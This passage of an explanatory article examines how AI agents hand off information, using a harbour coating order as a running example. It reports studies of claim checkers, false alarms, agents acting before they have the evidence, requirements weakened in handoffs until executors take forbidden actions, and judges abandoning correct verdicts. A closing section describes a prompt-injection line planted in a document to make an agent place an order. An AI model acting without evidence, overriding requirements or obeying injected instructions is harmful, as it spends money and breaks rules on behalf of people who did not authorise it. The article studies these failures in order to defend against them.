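| No faithfulness checker | −0.03 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness checker also handles exact values | 0.00 | 1.01 |
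| No claim checks of either kind | −0.03 | 0.60 |

Access to the record made five times as much difference as checking the claims drawn from it. Putting the whole record in context added very little benefit at three times the cost, which favours giving agents references they can open. The faithfulness checker provided all of the benefit of claim checking and accounted for about a third of the total cost. Comparing exact values by program made no measurable difference, partly because few claims in this test contained them. Summaries with many corrosion figures would contain more values for the program to compare.

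Sauron's verdicts differed from the human judgements on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. In 62 of those cases, the disagreement was about the meaning of the criterion rather than the evidence. For example, one criterion required a report to give a billing date of May 22, 2026. The report gave "May 22" without the year, which Sauron marked wrong and the annotators accepted.

All the personal-assistant tasks came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8. The faults were also planted by editing records, so the 97 per cent detection rate may not hold for mistakes agents make by themselves.

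### Checking a thousand claims for a dollar

Han and colleagues' checker is much cheaper, at 95 cents per thousand claims with GPT-5-mini. Sending each claim separately with its full source cost $12.84 per thousand and gave an F1 of 87.3 out of 100. Checking up to 20 claims from the same web page together cut the cost to $3.46 and raised F1 to 91.6. Sending only the two most relevant chunks of each page, about 1,000 tokens apiece, cut the cost to 95 cents but lowered F1 back to 87.3.

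For the hundred claims in the coating summaries, that last step would save about 25 cents. A harbour is at stake, so the agent should send the fuller text, though 30,000-token reports would probably cost more than the web pages in this test.

The cheapest version was right on 77.0 per cent of the original test claims. Of 100 claims that two people had labelled, 82 had support in their sources and 5 did not, so a checker that approved all 87 would have scored 94 per cent. The 77.0 per cent figure is consistent with 67 correct answers on those 87 claims, which leaves 20 mistakes. At most 5 of these can have been unsupported claims that the checker approved. The other 15 or more were supported claims that it rejected, at least 18 per cent of all the supported claims.

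The team created more unsupported examples by negating supported claims or changing their numbers. Accuracy on this altered set was 88.5 per cent. But a negated claim openly contradicts its source, while "cuts corrosion by 40 per cent" agrees with part of the coating report. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the checker would notice a missing condition.

### Why most alarms can be false

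Suppose, as before, that 5 per cent of claims are wrong, and that the checker catches 80 per cent of the wrong claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the correct ones. If an agent checks 1,000 claims, the checker catches 40 of the 50 wrong ones but also flags 95 of the 950 correct ones, so only 40 of its 135 alarms (about 30 per cent) are real. If a person needs five minutes to investigate each alarm, the work takes more than 11 hours.

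In the checking rule's terms, with base rate p (the share of claims that are wrong), detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the ratio of real alarms to false ones is

p / (1 − p) × d / f

In the example, there are 19 correct claims for every wrong one, and the checker is eight times as likely to flag a wrong claim as a correct one. It therefore flags 8 wrong claims for every 19 correct ones.

Han and colleagues' checker would do worse than this. With d at 88.5 per cent and f at 18 per cent, the same 1,000 claims would produce about 44 real alarms and 171 false ones. Sauron would do better, but not as well as it did in its test, where about 30 per cent of the criteria had failed and 94 per cent of its alarms were right. If only 5 per cent had failed and its error rates stayed the same, about 68 per cent of its alarms would be right.

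*HALLMARK* shows how widely false-alarm rates vary. It contains 2,526 reference-list entries, some real and some with invented or incorrect details. The checkers have to decide whether each cited work exists as described, which is easier to define than whether it supports a claim. The last two columns below show the results of applying the formula to each checker's measured rates.

| Checker | Errors caught | False-alarm rate | Real alarms if 5% are wrong | Real alarms if 2% are wrong |
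|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 33% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 10% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 6% | 3% |
| Program first, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 58% | 35% |

The benchmark's researchers consider an error rate of 2 per cent realistic for papers submitted to a conference. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3.2 catches nearly twice as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a reviewer would have to investigate almost 40 of its alarms to find one real error. With Gemini, the reviewer would have to investigate only about six, but Gemini would miss more than half of the errors.

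Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more errors, but its flags were no more likely to be correct. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many real papers. A harbour agent would make the same mistake if it searched a report for "sea water", found nothing and marked a claim as contradicted instead of undecided.

In the bottom row, a program settles the clear cases and sends only the uncertain ones to a model with search tools. This gave the best results, but the program's developers also built the benchmark, so they treat its score as an upper limit. The other false-alarm rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. In a smaller test of four models, changing the prompt's wording moved a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, so a developer needs to measure the rate with the exact prompt the checker will use.

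### When a second reading is independent

A second checker can remove many false alarms. Suppose two checkers each have the rates from the worked example, and the agent acts only on claims that both flag. If their mistakes are independent, the 95 false alarms fall to about 10 and the 40 correct flags to 32. If the second checker makes the same mistakes as the first, the numbers stay at 95 and 40. If it repeats half of the false alarms, about 48 remain.

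Two different models can make the same mistake when they check a claim against the same passage. If both see only "Corrosion fell by 40 per cent", both will probably approve the claim, and a third probably would too. The second model adds more if it opens the original report and looks for anything that limits the result.

*HALLMARK* reports some evidence that a shared procedure has a similar effect. In runs collected at the same time, the false-alarm rate without tools was 41 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 13 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When both could use the same reference-checking tool, the rates were 47 and 43 per cent. Similar rates do not prove that the models flagged the same references, but switching models barely lowered the rate when both used the tool.

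A model can make the same mistake in both readings. One that does not recognise "immersion in deionised water" as a fresh-water test, for example, will probably miss the condition both times. Sauron's investigator and faithfulness checker are separate calls to the same model, so they share any such gap in knowledge.

A model may also change its verdict on a second reading because of the prompt's layout rather than the source. Gupta had GPT-4o choose the more useful of two explanations, then repeated the question with their order reversed. It chose whichever came first in 83 per cent of 300 calls and changed its answer for 66 per cent of the pairs. The model is old and did not see the evidence, so the test does not measure how well current models check claims.

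A checker that sees the first answer may also be inclined to agree with it. To guard against this, Sauron withholds the investigator's conversation from the faithfulness checker. Sanayei and colleagues did not test this isolation separately. They removed the checker altogether, so the 0.03 gain in F1 from including the checker does not show whether isolating it helps.

Yan's account of Cognition's code reviewer doesn't settle the question either, because it includes no comparison, and the models Ganz and colleagues tested were continuing a task rather than checking claims. A direct test would give one checker the same claims and passages twice, once with the first model's answer and reasoning and once without, and compare the errors it missed each time.

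## Why access to the source does not guarantee the right action

A harbour agent with access to the coating report can still order the wrong product. The words "in fresh water" change the order only if four conditions all hold.

| Condition | How the harbour order goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The source is available | The handoff names the report, but the agent has no permission to read it. |
| The agent opens it | The locator works, but the agent orders from the summary because the 40 per cent figure looks complete. |
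| The agent understands it | The agent reads that sea-water exposure "is not yet complete" and concludes that the coating has passed so far. |
| The agent lets it govern the action | The agent notes correctly that nobody has finished the sea-water test, then orders the coating because delivery is urgent. |

Better storage and permissions prevent most failures of availability. The other three depend on what the agent does with a source it could read.

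### Sources that agents do not open

Research agents often cite pages they have not opened. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol opened 16 to 30 per cent of the pages it cited, depending on the set of questions, while Claude Opus 5.5 opened at most 2.3 per cent. In 45 of 65 reports on one set, GPT-5.6 Luna opened none of the pages it cited. The models may still have read parts of these pages, because search results include some page text that the researchers could not see. The agents also found the pages themselves, so the rates could be quite different for references they receive in a handoff.

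*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) tested whether agents establish the necessary facts before they act. For example, an agent must confirm that a charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund before refunding it. Finding the right amount on another charge does not count. A program compared each action with what the agent had seen by then, for ten combinations of a model and the software that runs it.

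On tasks that called for a single action, agents acted too early in between 37.0 and 66.9 per cent of the runs in which they acted. When agents had all the evidence first, nine of the ten combinations completed the task at least 93 per cent of the time, and the tenth did so 83 per cent of the time. For simple actions, the main difficulty was therefore getting agents to look at the evidence before acting. Knowing when an action is justified did not ensure that agents completed the task. Three combinations judged at least 95 per cent of the cases correctly when asked for a verdict, but completed at most 52 per cent of the same cases when they had to investigate and act.

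A developer can require an agent to open the source. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* describes a 2026 design in which an agent must check the original text of a company's financial disclosure at least four times before choosing between two summaries of it. Under this rule, a harbour agent would have to open the coating report, but it could still open the wrong section.

### Evidence that agents find but do not use

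An agent that looks for a test result may act even if the test is unfinished. In a further experiment with three of the combinations, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 tasks. The agents acted less often than before, but still acted in 46.5 to 53.5 per cent of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they also called the affected tool, though not necessarily before acting.

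In 22 of the tasks, the team changed a record so that it ruled out the action. This lowered the rate of action by 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points, compared with 37.2 to 45.2 when a record was missing. The tasks differed somewhat between the two comparisons, but the agents seem to respond more to evidence against an action than to missing evidence for it. A failed sea-water test would therefore probably deter the harbour agent more than an unfinished one, although neither justifies the order.

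Agents also leave information unused even when it is already in their context. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) tracked the notes that memory systems gave coding agents in 8,000 software repair attempts. Depending on the system, the agents did not use 51 to 80 per cent of the relevant notes. Leaving a note unused is not always a mistake, because in two of the three systems most deliveries repeated text the agent could still see. The study covers stored notes rather than original sources.

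An agent can also read a source and still favour what it already believes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reversed the evidence in data that agents had to analyse. On ten tasks about genes, the agents followed the reversed evidence in 58 per cent of runs when they could see the genes' names, and in 93 per cent when meaningless identifiers replaced the names. A harbour agent might similarly trust a brand known for marine paint over the test results it is given. The agent that places the order needs the product's name, but a separate agent could compare the test results without seeing it.

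### Requirements that turn into remarks

An agent can understand a condition and still treat it as something to mention rather than a reason to stop. Sun and colleagues distinguish "semantic availability", where the next agent can still see the information, from "operational preservation", where the information still limits what that agent may do.

In the main example, a document needs a security review before anyone sends it to a vendor. A reviewing agent correctly reports that the approval is missing. The handoff mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality, so it no longer conveys that approval must come first. The final agent acknowledges the gap and asks to send the document anyway.

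Sun and colleagues describe a requirement of this kind by four fields,

z = (s, q, o, f)

where s is the instruction to stop, q is what must happen first, o is who can resolve the problem and f is what the agent may do in the meantime. Suppose the port requires a completed sea-water test for any coating it uses under water. Then s would be "do not order", q the completed test, o the laboratory, and f a different coating or a delay.

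The main experiment has 1,296 episodes across six model configurations. In each episode, a reviewer with the full record correctly identified the requirement, a model wrote the handoff, and an executor chose an action without access to the full policy. The permissions never changed, so any change in the requirement came from the handoff. The table shows some of the conditions.

| Form of the handoff | Episodes | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
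|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement passed on directly | 120 | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compression over several steps | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression that keeps a fixed set of fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |
| Requirement absorbed into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |

In ownership deferral, the handoff leaves an unresolved approval to whoever comes next and turns a named person's duty into an optional check. Compression over several steps damaged more of the requirements, but ownership deferral led to forbidden actions almost twice as often. This may be because leaving the check to someone else gives the executor an excuse to proceed, while missing details may not.

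A safe final action therefore does not show that the handoff was sound. In a separate comparison, a light summary weakened a quarter of the requirements without leading to any forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff weakened all of them and led to forbidden actions in 54.2 per cent of episodes. The most compressed versions led to forbidden actions in about 80 per cent, but they also included language that favoured meeting the deadline, so shortening alone may not explain the increase.

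The executor's instructions made these failures more likely. Sun and colleagues told it to treat the handoff as authoritative and to proceed despite caveats, so a handoff that turned a requirement into a caveat came close to permitting the forbidden action. Results differed widely between models. Pooled over all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning did so in 58.3 per cent of episodes. The tasks were synthetic and had short lists of possible actions, so these rates do not predict how often deployed agents would fail.

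### Repairing the handoff or checking the action

Sun and colleagues then tried two kinds of remedy on 64 damaged handoffs. They either restored the requirement in the handoff or left the handoff alone and changed what the executor saw when it acted. Each row below covers 128 runs because two executors acted on every handoff.

| Remedy | Executor recognises the requirement | Forbidden action | Handoffs that preserve the requirement |
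|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% | 4.7% |
| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Instruction to check the visible authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| Result of a permission lookup | 82.8% | 0% | 4.7% |

The 100 per cent in the last column follows from the scoring, which counts a handoff as preserved once it has all four fields, so the results are the changes in recognition and action. The full repair also replaced the recommended action with the safe alternative, but this does not explain the improvement, because there were still no forbidden actions when the researchers left the alternative out.

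The permission lookup prevented the forbidden action equally well but did not correct the handoff. If another agent later uses the same handoff to schedule the painters, it will still read that the missing approval is a formality. Sun and colleagues did not test the effect on later agents, so the extent of the harm is unknown. They also simulated the lookup by supplying its result in the prompt. A real purchasing system could refuse the order, but only if someone had recorded the sea-water requirement as a rule.

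In another comparison, newly written handoffs had one field restored at a time. Without repair, the executor took a forbidden action in 81.2 per cent of runs. Adding only the instruction to stop reduced this to zero, while adding only what had to happen before the action left it at 73.4 per cent. This matters for re-grounding because a laboratory report rarely includes instructions for its reader. It might state that the sea-water test is unfinished, but not that the port must therefore wait. The handoff therefore needs both the port's rule and the reference to the test. Similarly, in *Facts Without Rules*, explicit restrictions protected sensitive facts better than vague ones.

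### Reading the source after an earlier conclusion

If the harbour agent first reads a summary that ranks the coating top, it may open the report looking for confirmation. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) reports the closest test of this. Three agents in turn judged whether voters should recall each of 32 Taiwanese officials. Every agent had the same official evidence, and the second and third also received the previous agent's position and reasons. The researchers showed the first agent ten partisan comments to push its view in one direction.

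In 366 of 576 handoffs, the receiving model inherited a position that differed from the one it reached from the evidence alone. It changed the inherited position in 42 per cent of those cases. On average, it moved only 24 per cent of the way back to the position it had reached alone. Having the evidence therefore removed only part of the earlier judgement's influence. The questions were political and had no agreed answer, so the experiment measures influence rather than error.

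In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks with known answers, in which they judged whether another agent had completed its work. The judging agents had the other agent's full record and tools to inspect the result. The researchers then added one false sentence saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. Across four models and five datasets, this overturned up to 40 per cent of the verdicts the agents otherwise got right.

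In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly and still marked the work as failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it in 67 and 75 per cent of their harmful reversals, respectively. Both models were somewhat more likely to reverse a correct verdict when they investigated for longer. Harder cases may explain that pattern, but it gives little reason to expect more searching to solve the problem.

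An upstream agent's summary may influence a downstream agent less than an expert's verdict would. In a test of different wordings, attributing the claim to an earlier AI judge influenced Sonnet 4.6 less than attributing it to an expert, but still substantially. Asserting that a fault was present influenced it far more than asking it to check for one. For the coating, "check whether it has passed a sea-water test" is therefore safer to hand over than "suitable for the harbour".

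Warnings against relying on earlier verdicts have mixed results. A line telling Sonnet 4.6 to reach its own conclusion cut harmful reversals from 18 to 5 per cent, but it also cut the share of mistaken verdicts that were corrected, from 30 to 12 per cent. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports that random low scores, presented as an earlier evaluation, lowered the ratings that seven out of eight models gave, even though the models had the full text. Neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall effect in the case tested.

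Agents do not always defer to an earlier claim. When the requester in Lin and colleagues' experiment said that someone had already checked a missing record, the number of runs in which the agent acted fell from 20–23 out of 43 to 6–10. The agents may have noticed that the assurance conflicted with what their tools returned.

Keeping the source can also protect against a misleading correction. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) gave two models 24 tests each in which someone wrongly blamed a correct part of the model's answer. With the original source back in memory, both models gave the right value every time.

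None of these experiments gives agents the same source with and without a faulty factual summary, which would test the harbour case directly. They also do not compare reading the source first with reading the summary first. A developer could run both comparisons with the coating report and count how often the agent notices the fresh-water condition.

### Sources that are wrong, outdated or in conflict

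One objection to giving acting agents raw material is that the material may be wrong. Suppose the upstream agent read all ten reports, found that one laboratory had used a faulty instrument, and left that laboratory's figure out of the summary. A harbour agent that opens only that laboratory's report will see the figure without learning that the instrument was faulty. It may also trust the report more than the summary because the report is the original source, in which case re-grounding would undo the upstream agent's correction.

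Agents often accept wrong information from their tools. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered search results to include a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. On average, the fourteen models tested repeated the wrong answer in 68.0 per cent of the runs where they saw it. The average was still 56.4 per cent on questions the models had answered correctly without searching. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated the wrong answer about half the time.

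Some agents noticed the problem and continued anyway. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong number from a calculation tool, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88 to 96 per cent of cases and the correct number in 64 to 73 per cent. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2 per cent of the answers that used wrong content warned the user. Instructing models to check conflicting results by using tools again helped only a little, lowering the average rate of using wrong content in the search test from 75.4 to 70.0 per cent for six models.

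The upstream agent can reduce this risk by passing on its correction along with the source. For example, it could state that it excluded a figure because the instrument was faulty, and say where to find the evidence. If two sound reports disagree, the handoff should give both results with their dates and test conditions, so that the harbour agent can see whether one report replaces the other or whether they measured different things. A 40 per cent reduction in fresh water and a 5 per cent reduction in sea water do not conflict, and their average would be useful for neither. If the results still conflict, the claim is undecided, since the more recent report is not necessarily the better one.

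### Hostile instructions in raw documents

The second objection is that reading a source can be a security risk. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one sequence of tokens, and it does not reliably treat the documents as information only. A manufacturer could exploit this with an attack called prompt injection, adding a line to its coating report that tells any AI agent to order its product and ignore the others. If the harbour agent reads the line and can place orders, it may follow the instruction.

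A summary gives some protection, because the upstream agent may leave the line out. Even if that agent obeys the line and writes a misleading summary, the outsider's words can affect the order only through that summary. Re-grounding removes this protection, because the agent that acts reads the line directly. That agent should read the original text so that it doesn't miss conditions, but it should also avoid text written by outsiders, which may contain hostile instructions. Some security designs therefore separate the agent that reads untrusted documents from the agent that can spend money or change records.

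Hsu and colleagues' experiment suggests how much such a separation might help, although its ten comments were partisan opinions rather than instructions. The comments favouring recall shifted the agent that read them by 0.171 on a scale from −1 to 1. When only the first agent read them, the shift had fallen to 0.078 by the third agent. The later shifts were larger, by 0.032 on average, when every agent read the comments.

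Checking the first agent's written reasons against the comments would have revealed little of this influence, because only 4.9 per cent of the reasons repeated a claim from the comments. The form of the handoff made a larger difference. Later agents ended up 0.097 from their evidence-only positions when given the previous agent's position and reasons, but only 0.021 away when given its position and confidence without the reasons.

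Removing the reasons can also remove legitimate evidence. Hsu and colleagues showed a benefit from a narrow handoff but did not measure how it affects accuracy on ordinary tasks.

### Typed fields and separate readers

A typed field accepts only certain values, such as a number, a date or an item from a fixed list. For the coating, a reader with no power to place orders could fill in this record.

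| Field | Allowed values | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in corrosion | A number from 0 to 100 | 40 |
| Water used in the test | Fresh, sea, not stated | Fresh |
| Sea-water test | Passed, failed, unfinished, not found | Unfinished |
| Other limits on the result | Yes, no, unclear | Unclear |

Software rejects anything that doesn't fit the typed fields, so a hostile sentence cannot reach the harbour agent through them. But the document can still mislead the reader into entering a false value, such as "sea" instead of "fresh".

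They also lose any condition that has no field. A free-text comments field would let the reader report unexpected conditions, but it could also carry a hostile instruction. The last field in the table is a partial compromise. From a "yes" or "unclear", the harbour agent can tell that something is missing, but the answer contains none of the document's text. Exact quotations don't keep out hostile instructions, because software copies them as accurately as it copies test results.

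The harbour agent can make up for some missing fields by asking the reader new questions. Once it knows about the harbour, it could ask whether the coating has passed a test in salt water and accept only "yes", "no" or "not found". The agent would get an answer from the original report without reading it, but the reader can still give a wrong answer.

How strict the separation needs to be depends on who wrote the document and what the agent can do. The agent could reasonably read a report from the port's own laboratory directly if it is stored with a hash, since outsiders have had little chance to alter it. A manufacturer's brochure or an unknown web page should go to the separate reader. None of the experiments above compares direct reading, typed fields and a questioned reader on both lost conditions and hostile instructions, so they don't show which design is best overall.

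Software can also check the order itself, whichever agent reads the report. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) shows why such enforcement is needed. Its agents recognised that search results were useless but kept searching. Even after five such judgements in a row, most of the open models stopped searching and answered on no more than 0.4 per cent of questions. Only a rule in the surrounding software made every model stop in line with its own judgements. A purchasing system could likewise reject any underwater coating without a completed sea-water test on record. The harbour agent might still misread the report or obey a malicious instruction in it, but it could not order an untested coating unless the test record was also wrong.
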